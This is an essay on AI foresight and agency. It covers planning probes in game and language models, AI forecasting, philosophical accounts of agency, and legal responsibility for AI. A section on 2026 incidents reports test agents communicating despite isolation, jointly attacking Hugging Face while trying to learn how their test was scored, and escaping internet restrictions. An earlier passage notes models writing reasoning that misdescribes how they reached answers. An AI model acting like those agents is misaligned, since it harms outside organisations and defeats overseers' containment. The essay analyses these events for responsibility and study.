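| A box's route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results come from the last of the network's three layers. In the first layer, changing a box's route worked only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the routes in the system's activations also became more accurate. This extra time began to help the system solve more levels at about the point in training when its representations of future moves became clear.

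Even MuZero relied on a search that its designers wrote, whereas in the Sokoban system only the goal clearly came from the designers. They also made planning easier to learn by matching the network's layout to the grid and giving it three rounds of calculation before each step. Someone who credits the programmers with the system's foresight can point to those choices, but none of them contains a route or a method for finding one.

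The result also shows that the training method doesn't settle whether a system has foresight. The Q-learning agent and the Sokoban system both learned from reward, but only the Sokoban system represents squares it hasn't reached yet and uses those representations. In some examples it kept planning when the researchers made walls appear or disappear, which hadn't happened in training.

However, the evidence that the Sokoban agent weighs alternative routes comes mainly from individual examples. Sokoban is also a simple, orderly environment, and Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a general-purpose system can learn to plan in a general environment.

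### Choosing the rhyme first

Rhyming couplets raise the same question for language models. A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first strategy improvisation and the second planning.

Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025 the company's researchers reported that activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the end of the first line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activations, the model wrote, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed too, since "like a starving" leads naturally to an animal but not to a habit. They then inserted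 activations for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

Somebody may well have rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit" before, so the model could have borrowed the rhyme. But nobody at Anthropic chose "rabbit" for this line, and the model used that word to decide which words should come before it.

The evidence comes from a few examples, though, and Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that outsiders can't reproduce it because the model is private. They ran a simpler test on 23 open models. They took the average difference between a model's activations on lines that rhyme with "sing" and on lines that rhyme with "light", and added it to the activations at the end of a new first line. One model that had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" now wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

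To check whether the earlier words had changed to suit the rhyme, they hid the first line, removed the last word of the second, and had the model fill it in again. Without any intervention, every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. After an intervention, the models restored the new rhyme about as often.

But changing the end of the first line may only change the text available to the model when it produces the rhyme. A person improvising a couplet can look back at "sing" when she needs a rhyme, without having planned one. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared two places, the first line's rhyming word and the line break after it. In the largest model of each of the three families they tested, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. They then copied in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the second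 line switched to that rhyme.

| Model | Switched after a change at the rhyming word | Switched after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models in which the line break clearly mattered. In the other large models, the probe found information that the model hardly used at that point. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in only two of the model designs they tested, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

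Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, under which a model plans a word only if its representation of that word both makes it produce the word later and shapes the text in between. When they changed the rhyme activations of the larger Qwen-3 models in couplets, the last word often changed, but the words before it didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the original words had. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' results, which also covered Qwen-3 models. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they checked the earlier words, which could have hidden any help those words gave.

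The researchers did find planning on a much smaller scale, a very short-range form of foresight. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, and it did worse when the researchers suppressed its activations for the upcoming word.

Both groups found that planning increased with model size, and the leading models of 2026 are probably much better at it than these small open ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on text might not encourage planning, because the text supplies "an" before "accountant" even when the model has failed to prepare for the word by choosing "an" itself. A model that learns by acting must continue from its own earlier choices, so reinforcement learning may encourage planning more.

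### When the plan is in writing

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but what they write may not describe how they reached the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the one. Its activations showed that one set of calculations had instead estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations that justified it.

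So the shop-repairing agent's warning about the old orders could be an afterthought. A researcher could test this by editing the written warning and checking whether the agent still converts the old orders first.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, argued that written reasoning also collapses on long problems. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 take 1,023. The models did well with a few disks, but beyond a certain number their success rate fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method didn't prevent the collapse.

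Alex Lawsen replied that the tests were partly to blame. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and models scored zero for not solving them. A full list of moves could also exceed the length limit on a model's answer, since 15 disks take 32,767 moves. Models did well when he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves. A replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues the same year partly supported both sides. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the puzzles had solutions, but they still struggled with about eight disks, even when they could answer in stages.

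In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They gave a language model the strategy to follow, prompted it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. Models have since improved quickly at unfamiliar games that require long runs of actions, as their 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

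The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of foresight because a player can solve it by following a rule, without considering any later position. The player moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction round the pegs, and makes the only other legal move in between. The Nim machine doesn't consider later positions either. A model that loses its place after several hundred moves is bad at following a rule for a long time, which the million-move system does well. The collapse is a reason not to trust fluent reasoning on long tasks, but it doesn't show that models can't look ahead, or that the plans they complete belong to their programmers.

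### Predicting what nobody knows yet

In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a test for AI forecasters. Metaculus said one advantage of the test is that the answers can't be in a model's training data, as the solution to a puzzle may be, because events such as next month's election haven't happened yet. People were still ahead at the time, but Metaculus projected that AI systems could overtake its community of users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

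In July the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on its ForecastBench questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

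Metaculus compares each forecast with everyone else's. In the simplest case, a player who gave probability $p$ to what actually happened scores

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p}{q},$$

where $q$ is the geometric average of the probabilities that the other players gave it. Suppose they all think a law has a 60% chance of passing, and one player says 80%. If it passes, she gets $100\ln(0.8/0.6)$, or about 29 points. If it doesn't, she gets $100\ln(0.2/0.4)$, or about −69. If the chance really is 80%, she can expect to gain about 9 points on average. Had she exaggerated and said 95%, she would have gained 46 points or lost 208, for an expected loss of about 5. The scoring therefore rewards players for stating the probabilities they believe, and a run of bold guesses is a bad way to win.

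The evidence isn't conclusive. Parity on ForecastBench means that the data can't distinguish AI systems from skilled people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens the tournament successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but a market with many gamblers will produce some spectacular winners by luck. FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth in the Cup, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

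### How much the forecasters borrow

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models in a specialised harness. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which FutureSearch's system estimated the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that 50 years of work on vaccines had failed, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness.

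People discovered and wrote down nearly all of those facts. Human forecasters rely on other people's reporting too, so a critic who says the system borrowed its forecast would have to say the same of them. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. The officials who published those documents supplied evidence, but the agent had to work out what that evidence implied about each question.

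Copying published forecasts would be a more serious kind of borrowing. Under Metaculus's formula, a system that repeated the other players' geometric average would score zero. Repeating the crowd's median could score somewhat higher, because a few terrible forecasts lower the average. Copying might therefore explain part of a good result, but it would less easily explain a trading profit, because someone who always agrees with the market price has no reason to expect a profit from betting against it.

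The harness matters too. Mantic, another forecasting company, gives its system paywalled data, and some developers have models from several companies research and debate a question. Developers can also test a system on old questions, using snapshots of the information available at the time, to see which instructions would have worked better. Yet *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts plain models only about six months behind these specialised systems. If that is right, the harness gives them a useful lead but doesn't account for most of their ability.

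Nobody could have stored the outcomes, though a programmer could have stored good advice, such as to start with how often similar things have happened. Unlike the rule for Nim, that advice doesn't contain the answers. It includes no estimate for colds in 2040, for example. Anyone who attributes the foresight to the programmer therefore has to credit her with a prediction she never made, from evidence she may never have read. These results are much easier to explain if the system does the predicting.

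Foresight requires using a prediction to decide something, such as using the 7% estimate to decide whether to fund a vaccine. FutureSearch's trading comes closer to foresight than the estimate alone, because the company bets where its system disagrees with the market. But choosing well usually requires predicting what would follow from each action, and AI systems have been weaker at that. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another. The experts consulted for the *Agenda* expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

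### What these results can't show about needs

None of these results could refute the view that only a being with needs can have foresight. An intervention can show that a chess network uses information about h4, but it would give the same result whether or not checkmate mattered to the network. If the Preseen developer's bets had failed, he would have lost $35, but on Jonas's view nothing would have gone wrong for the software.

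A more relevant development is that some systems now choose what to predict. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future and estimate the probabilities. Jonas's best argument was that needs determine which predictions are worth making, and these models seem to choose without having needs. But Mantic's customers include a large American company that wants to know how regulation of its industry might develop. A defender of Jonas can grant that the system predicts well and still say that the questions are worth asking because of what the company stands to lose, so better forecasts wouldn't change that reply.

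## What this means for calling AI systems agents and for who is answerable

Companies sell language models that can plan and use tools under the name "AI agents". Calling a system an agent can mean that it acts on goals, that the goals are its own, or that it is answerable for what it does.

In people too, acting on one's own goal and being answerable for the act don't always go together. A two-year-old who throws her cup across the room to get attention is acting on her own goal, but nobody holds her answerable for the stain. A clerk who shreds evidence because her boss told her to is still answerable for it, even though the goal was his.

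People who discuss AI often shift from one meaning of "agent" to another. IVADO (2026), a Canadian research consortium, reported on a symposium about this problem. Computer scientists usually describe agents without assuming that they have experiences or moral responsibility, whereas philosophers typically think of agents as members of a moral community. A writer may say that an AI system "decided" something in the computer scientists' sense, then treat the system as morally responsible for the decision.

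The dispute over foresight bears most directly on whether a system acts on goals, because looking ahead is one way of doing so. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) treats long-term planning as one of five features that together determine how much of an agent a system is. The others are goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, and acting for reasons. A chess program would rate well for planning and badly for affecting the world. None of the five features requires that the system can be blamed for what it does.

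### Whether a useful description makes a real agent

A sceptic might say that it is merely convenient to talk about a program's goals, and that in reality there is only a mechanism. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers this objection while defending a bolder claim, that some AI systems could have free will. He sets three conditions, which he applies equally to people, animals and machines:

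1. The system is an intentional agent, which means that it acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities, so there is more than one thing it could do.
3. It has causal control, which means that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. Without them it would have acted otherwise, and with them it would have done the same in similar circumstances.

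Dennett sometimes treated a system's predictability from the intentional stance, which means predicting its behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it, as what makes it an agent. List treats that predictability only as evidence of agency. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move. Similarly, if nobody can explain a system's behaviour well without mentioning its beliefs and goals, that is a reason to think it has them. List adds that a mechanical description of a system doesn't rule out one in terms of goals. A neuroscientist could describe everything that happens in a woman's brain as she votes, and it would still be true that she voted for a party because she preferred its policies.

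The second condition looks hard for a computer to meet, since a deterministic program's exact state settles what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a delivery robot expects rain and wants to keep its parcels dry, and two exact hardware states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both fit this description. From $s_1$ it will wait under a bridge, and from $s_2$ it will cover the parcels and carry on. If we know the exact state, only one future is possible, but if we know only that the robot is in the broader state $M = \{s_1, s_2\}$, both are open. List thinks the broader level is the relevant one because we explain choices at that level.

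But a tossed coin is open in the same sense. "She tossed it" leaves both heads and tails possible, even if the coin's exact motion settles the result. This kind of openness is therefore not enough for choice, and List needs his other two conditions to exclude the coin. Researchers can test the third condition. When they altered the route represented in the Sokoban system's activations, the system usually took the other route, as List would expect if the representation made the difference.

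List doesn't think a chess computer has free will. He would say that something chooses only if describing it that way is clearly better than the alternatives, and a chess computer can be described without mentioning choice, as a rule that assigns a move to each position. But nobody could write out the move for every position. In practice, one would have to state the rule by specifying the scores and the search, and List concedes in a footnote that a description that relies on the scores may still involve choice.

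List's test also depends on what investigators can explain. He says a system qualifies, as people do, if it is too complicated to explain in any other way. If researchers later learned to explain its weights completely, it would be odd if that made the system lose its free will. List can reply that the researchers have lost a piece of evidence for its free will and the system hasn't changed, but then the mechanical explanation of the chess computer doesn't prove that it lacks free will either.

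The chess program looks ahead whether or not it has free will, so foresight seems to require less than List's kind of agency. List says responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought, which is why a great ape might choose freely and still not be to blame. His three conditions don't specify where a goal must come from, so a system could meet them all while working entirely on someone else's behalf.

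### Floridi on acting without understanding

Luciano Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, calls AI systems agents but denies that they think. A sea wave changes a beach but can't learn to change it differently. A language model can improve its behaviour through reinforcement learning. Floridi regards this as a new kind of agency, which succeeds without any need to "understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". He would rename the field "artificial agency".

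Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Floridi's work, gives the example of a dishwasher. It gets plates as clean as a person would, by a completely different process, and it can do so only because engineers enclosed it in a box that suits it. Floridi calls this "enveloping" and thinks people are rearranging much of the world to suit AI in the same way. If so, some of the credit for an AI system's success belongs to people who never worked on its code, such as whoever put a shop's orders into a tidy database.

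Some of Floridi's evidence is out of date. In January 2023 he asked ChatGPT to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, and it failed to give the answer, Laura. That mistake is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. His general claim is also too strong in one respect. A chess program that plays out two moves and compares the results has considered them in an ordinary sense, whether or not it understands chess. Unlike a dishwasher, which never represents a clean plate, the Sokoban system represents squares it hasn't reached.

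Floridi could accept this and say that representing a square isn't understanding it. He would then be conceding that the system has foresight but denying that it has understanding. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) takes up his more recent writing on artificial agency and divides the agency of AI into computational, social and legal dimensions. Under this division, a system could plan well and still have no legal standing.

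### The landmine in the field

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that computers are part of the moral world but are not moral agents. On the traditional account she uses, an action has to meet five conditions: an agent has mental states, including an intention to act; the agent does something outwardly; the mental states cause that behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

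Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these except the first. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her and see a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Their beliefs and desires are identical, so Johnson attributes the difference to John's "intending to act", which she says comes from his freedom. She says computers have no such intendings.

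Her argument for this has a gap. She considers the reply that some computers aren't deterministic either, and answers that we can't know whether they are free in the way people are. That would justify saying that we can't tell whether computers are independent moral agents, but she concludes that they "are not and can never be".

Johnson's account of what computers do contribute is more persuasive. Suppose soldiers lay a landmine, and years after the war a child steps on it and dies. The mine went off without anyone operating it, and neither the soldiers nor the designer meant to kill that child. But it would be absurd to treat the explosion as a natural accident, like a rockfall, because the designer made the mine to explode under pressure and the soldiers chose the field. Johnson says that designer, artefact and user act together, and that we can examine the part each played.

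Johnson applies this to a program that damages other people's computers and gets better at it with practice, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She says their ignorance "makes no difference" and just means that they took a risk by building and running something they didn't fully understand.

Unlike Samuel, Johnson doesn't need to trace the result back to the designer's intentions, because she holds designers answerable for deciding to make the thing and let people use it. But the landmine did not predict where the child would walk, whereas an AI agent could do harm by working out a plan that none of its makers thought of. Johnson can still tell us who should answer for that harm, but she can't conclude that the makers did the planning.

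### A designer who foresees everything

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined the opposite of Johnson's designer in his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the state of things at any moment settle everything that happens later. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows all the laws and the exact state of the universe, so she can calculate what kind of zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into a person who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote atom by atom in a woman named Mary.

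The zygote becomes Ernie, a thoughtful man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he considers his reasons, judges that a certain action would be best, and does it. The event Diana wanted then happens. She hasn't interfered since she made the zygote.

Mele used the story to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can act freely and be responsible even if determinism is true:

1. Because of the way Diana made him, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for what he does.
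2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and the origin of an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Some compatibilists reject the first step. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer retells the story with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie because they want him to perform that action when he grows up. Fischer thinks their intention is plainly irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for it thirty years later. Mele objected that hopeful parents can't ensure that their child will do what they want. He gave John and Mary Diana's knowledge and asked whether readers still felt the same.

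Mele has changed only what the parents know. If Diana had sneezed and the atoms had fallen into the same arrangement by accident, Ernie would have lived the same life and weighed the same reasons. It is hard to see how Diana's calculation could make his decision any less his, though many readers may feel that it does. Fischer returned to the argument in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), where he agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on a person's history. He thinks that something must have happened in that history, not just that certain things didn't, and Ernie had thirty years to acquire a history of his own.

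Other critics accept that Ernie isn't responsible but reject the second step, as *Manipulation and the Zygote Argument* does. One reason is that Diana intended Ernie's action and made sure it would happen, while nobody did the same for an ordinary person's actions. On this view, ordinary people can still be responsible even though Ernie isn't. But it also means that Ernie could be blameless for an act while his exact double, who came about naturally, was guilty of it.

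*The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015) contends that Mele's original conclusion, that determinism prevents free will, didn't follow from his premises. It reports that he then weakened the conclusion to say only that the two don't occur together. The difference matters because two things can fail to occur together without one preventing the other.

Even if Mele is right about responsibility, Diana's foresight doesn't cancel Ernie's, just as one astronomer's prediction of an eclipse doesn't cancel another's. Block's programmers wrote out every reply in advance so that their machine would never have to think of one. Diana's plan, by contrast, works only because Ernie will look ahead and make up his mind, as she foresaw.

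Blame doesn't have to be divided either. A hired killer isn't half as guilty because someone else planned the murder too. Ernie could be fully responsible for what he did, and Diana fully responsible for arranging it.

Unlike Diana, the developers of an AI agent often can't say what it will do in the next half hour, let alone in thirty years. So even someone who thinks Diana's foresight takes away Ernie's freedom can't make a similar argument about AI systems. The problem is instead that an AI system may do something harmful that no human foresaw.

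### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he reasoned that the less people can control what a complex technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. If the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is responsible for what it does.

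*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes how responsibility for an AI system's actions could dissipate among the people involved when a case reaches court. The developer may not have had the state of mind that the law requires, and the user may have been too far removed from the decision. Responsibility doesn't pass to the system either, because an AI system can't have legal duties.

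Johnson would answer that the developer and the user knew they were taking a risk. In many legal systems, people who keep tigers must pay if one bites a neighbour, even if they weren't careless and couldn't have predicted which neighbour it would be. This is called strict liability. A legislature could impose it on the developers of AI agents, so that someone would always have to pay for the harm, though there might still be no one who deserves blame.

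Under the ordinary law of negligence, too, a defendant can be liable for harm she didn't foresee if a reasonable person in her position would have foreseen it. The details don't have to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight took a lamp inside to explore, and it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held it was enough that anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a paraffin lamp.

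Similarly, a chess programmer can know that her program will find a checkmate without knowing which one. Foresight may be enough for blame even when it is too general to count as planning the move.

Liability in negligence has limits. In the 1961 case *The Wagon Mound*, a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The court accepted that the defendants couldn't reasonably have known that that kind of oil would burn on water, so they were not liable in negligence for the fire.

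An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the question of how much care to take as a comparison. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), he suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of taking it, $P$ is the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ is how bad the harm would be. Suppose that a company could isolate an AI agent properly for $1 million, and that otherwise there is a 2% chance of it doing $80 million of damage. The expected loss is $1.6 million, so the company ought to spend the money. It can't excuse itself by saying that it never imagined the particular damage that occurred. The hard part is estimating $P$ for a system that nobody has run before.

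So Matthias's responsibility gap is real but narrower than it looks. A surprising harm falls into it only if no reasonable developer could have anticipated that kind of harm and no rule of strict liability applies.

A small Canadian case shows how a tribunal may react when a company denies responsibility for its software. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and ordered the airline to pay.

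Timaite and Castelle (2025) warn in *Agents Without Agency* that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the company to an opaque neural network. We can therefore be suspicious when a company says it isn't answerable because its system was an agent, without denying that the system planned anything. An employer answers for much of what her employees do at work, even though they can think for themselves.

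### Measuring how much a system seems to intend

Chiappetta and Mahari would rather deal with the gap before anything goes wrong. They propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence, and taking the average:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}.$$

The higher the average, the more closely people should supervise the system. Their example is a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer. It anticipates legal risks, revises clauses without being asked and continues this work through several drafts. They give it about 3.0, in the second-highest of five bands, and suggest that the lawyer should have to approve important clauses.

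The average can hide what matters most, though. A system that scores 3 on everything averages 3.0, and so does one that scores 4 on purpose, volition and commitment, 3 on coherence and 0 on foresight. The second system pursues its aims persistently without foreseeing the consequences, and most people would want to supervise it far more closely. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores when deciding what to restrict, and they describe the scheme as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

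They also suggest making a system safer by limiting how far ahead it plans, but this could make it less safe. The shop-repairing agent kept the old orders readable because it looked one step further than its instructions required.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

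Nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. If the agents worked out together how to do it, they didn't borrow that plan from the engineers in any useful sense. As with Wiener's war-game machine, the people in charge would have stopped the test if they had foreseen the result.

The attack may still have been foreseeable. The test was meant to measure how well the agents could break into computers, and a reasonable person might expect such agents to break into the wrong one. The attempt to isolate them is evidence that somebody had thought of this danger and taken some care to prevent it. A negligence claim would therefore depend mostly on whether the isolation was good enough, and very little on whether anyone had imagined 700 agents acting together.

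Each incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. On 20 September, according to OpenAI, an agent in one of its training runs got round a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company could no longer say that nobody had thought agents might leave their test environment, whatever it could have said in July.

OpenAI identified the agents in the July attack as its own, moved to contain them, and later paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Johnson would want responsibility handled this way. People can investigate what the agents predicted and why they acted, as METR did, and still demand an answer from the company that built and ran them.

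### Who gets the credit

The same questions arise when a machine produces something good. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years asking patent offices and courts to recognise his AI systems as inventors and artists. He says one of them, DABUS, came up with a food container and a flashing emergency light by itself, and he named it as the only inventor of both.

Thaler has lost his cases almost everywhere, mostly because of how legislators worded the law. In *Thaler v Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court noted that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual" and held that this means a human being. The judges said they therefore did not need to consider the nature of invention. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023. It said the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used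 DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

An Australian judge accepted in 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor, but a higher court overturned his decision the next year. South Africa granted Thaler a patent without examining the substance of the question. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an applicant must name a human inventor but may add that an AI system was involved.

The result in copyright has been the same. Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and listed another of his systems as the author. In *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court pointed out that the Copyright Act is written for authors who can own property, have heirs and sign documents, and that the length of copyright usually depends on when the author dies, none of which fits a machine. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and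 used the system, but the court didn't consider this argument because he had given it up earlier in the case. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

None of these courts decided whether the foresight or creativity was the system's or Thaler's. The British judges assumed that his account of how DABUS worked was true. A court could rule against DABUS and still believe that it had thought of the food container by itself, just as a child can write a good story but be too young to sign a contract for it.

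Foresight could matter more if a designer claimed the credit. Under American patent law, an inventor must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete thing. An engineer who built a system and first learned of the food container by reading its output would have trouble meeting that test. If the system can't be the inventor either, the invention may have none. Patent law requires her to have actually had the idea, whereas a court can hold her liable for harm that she didn't foresee but ought to have.
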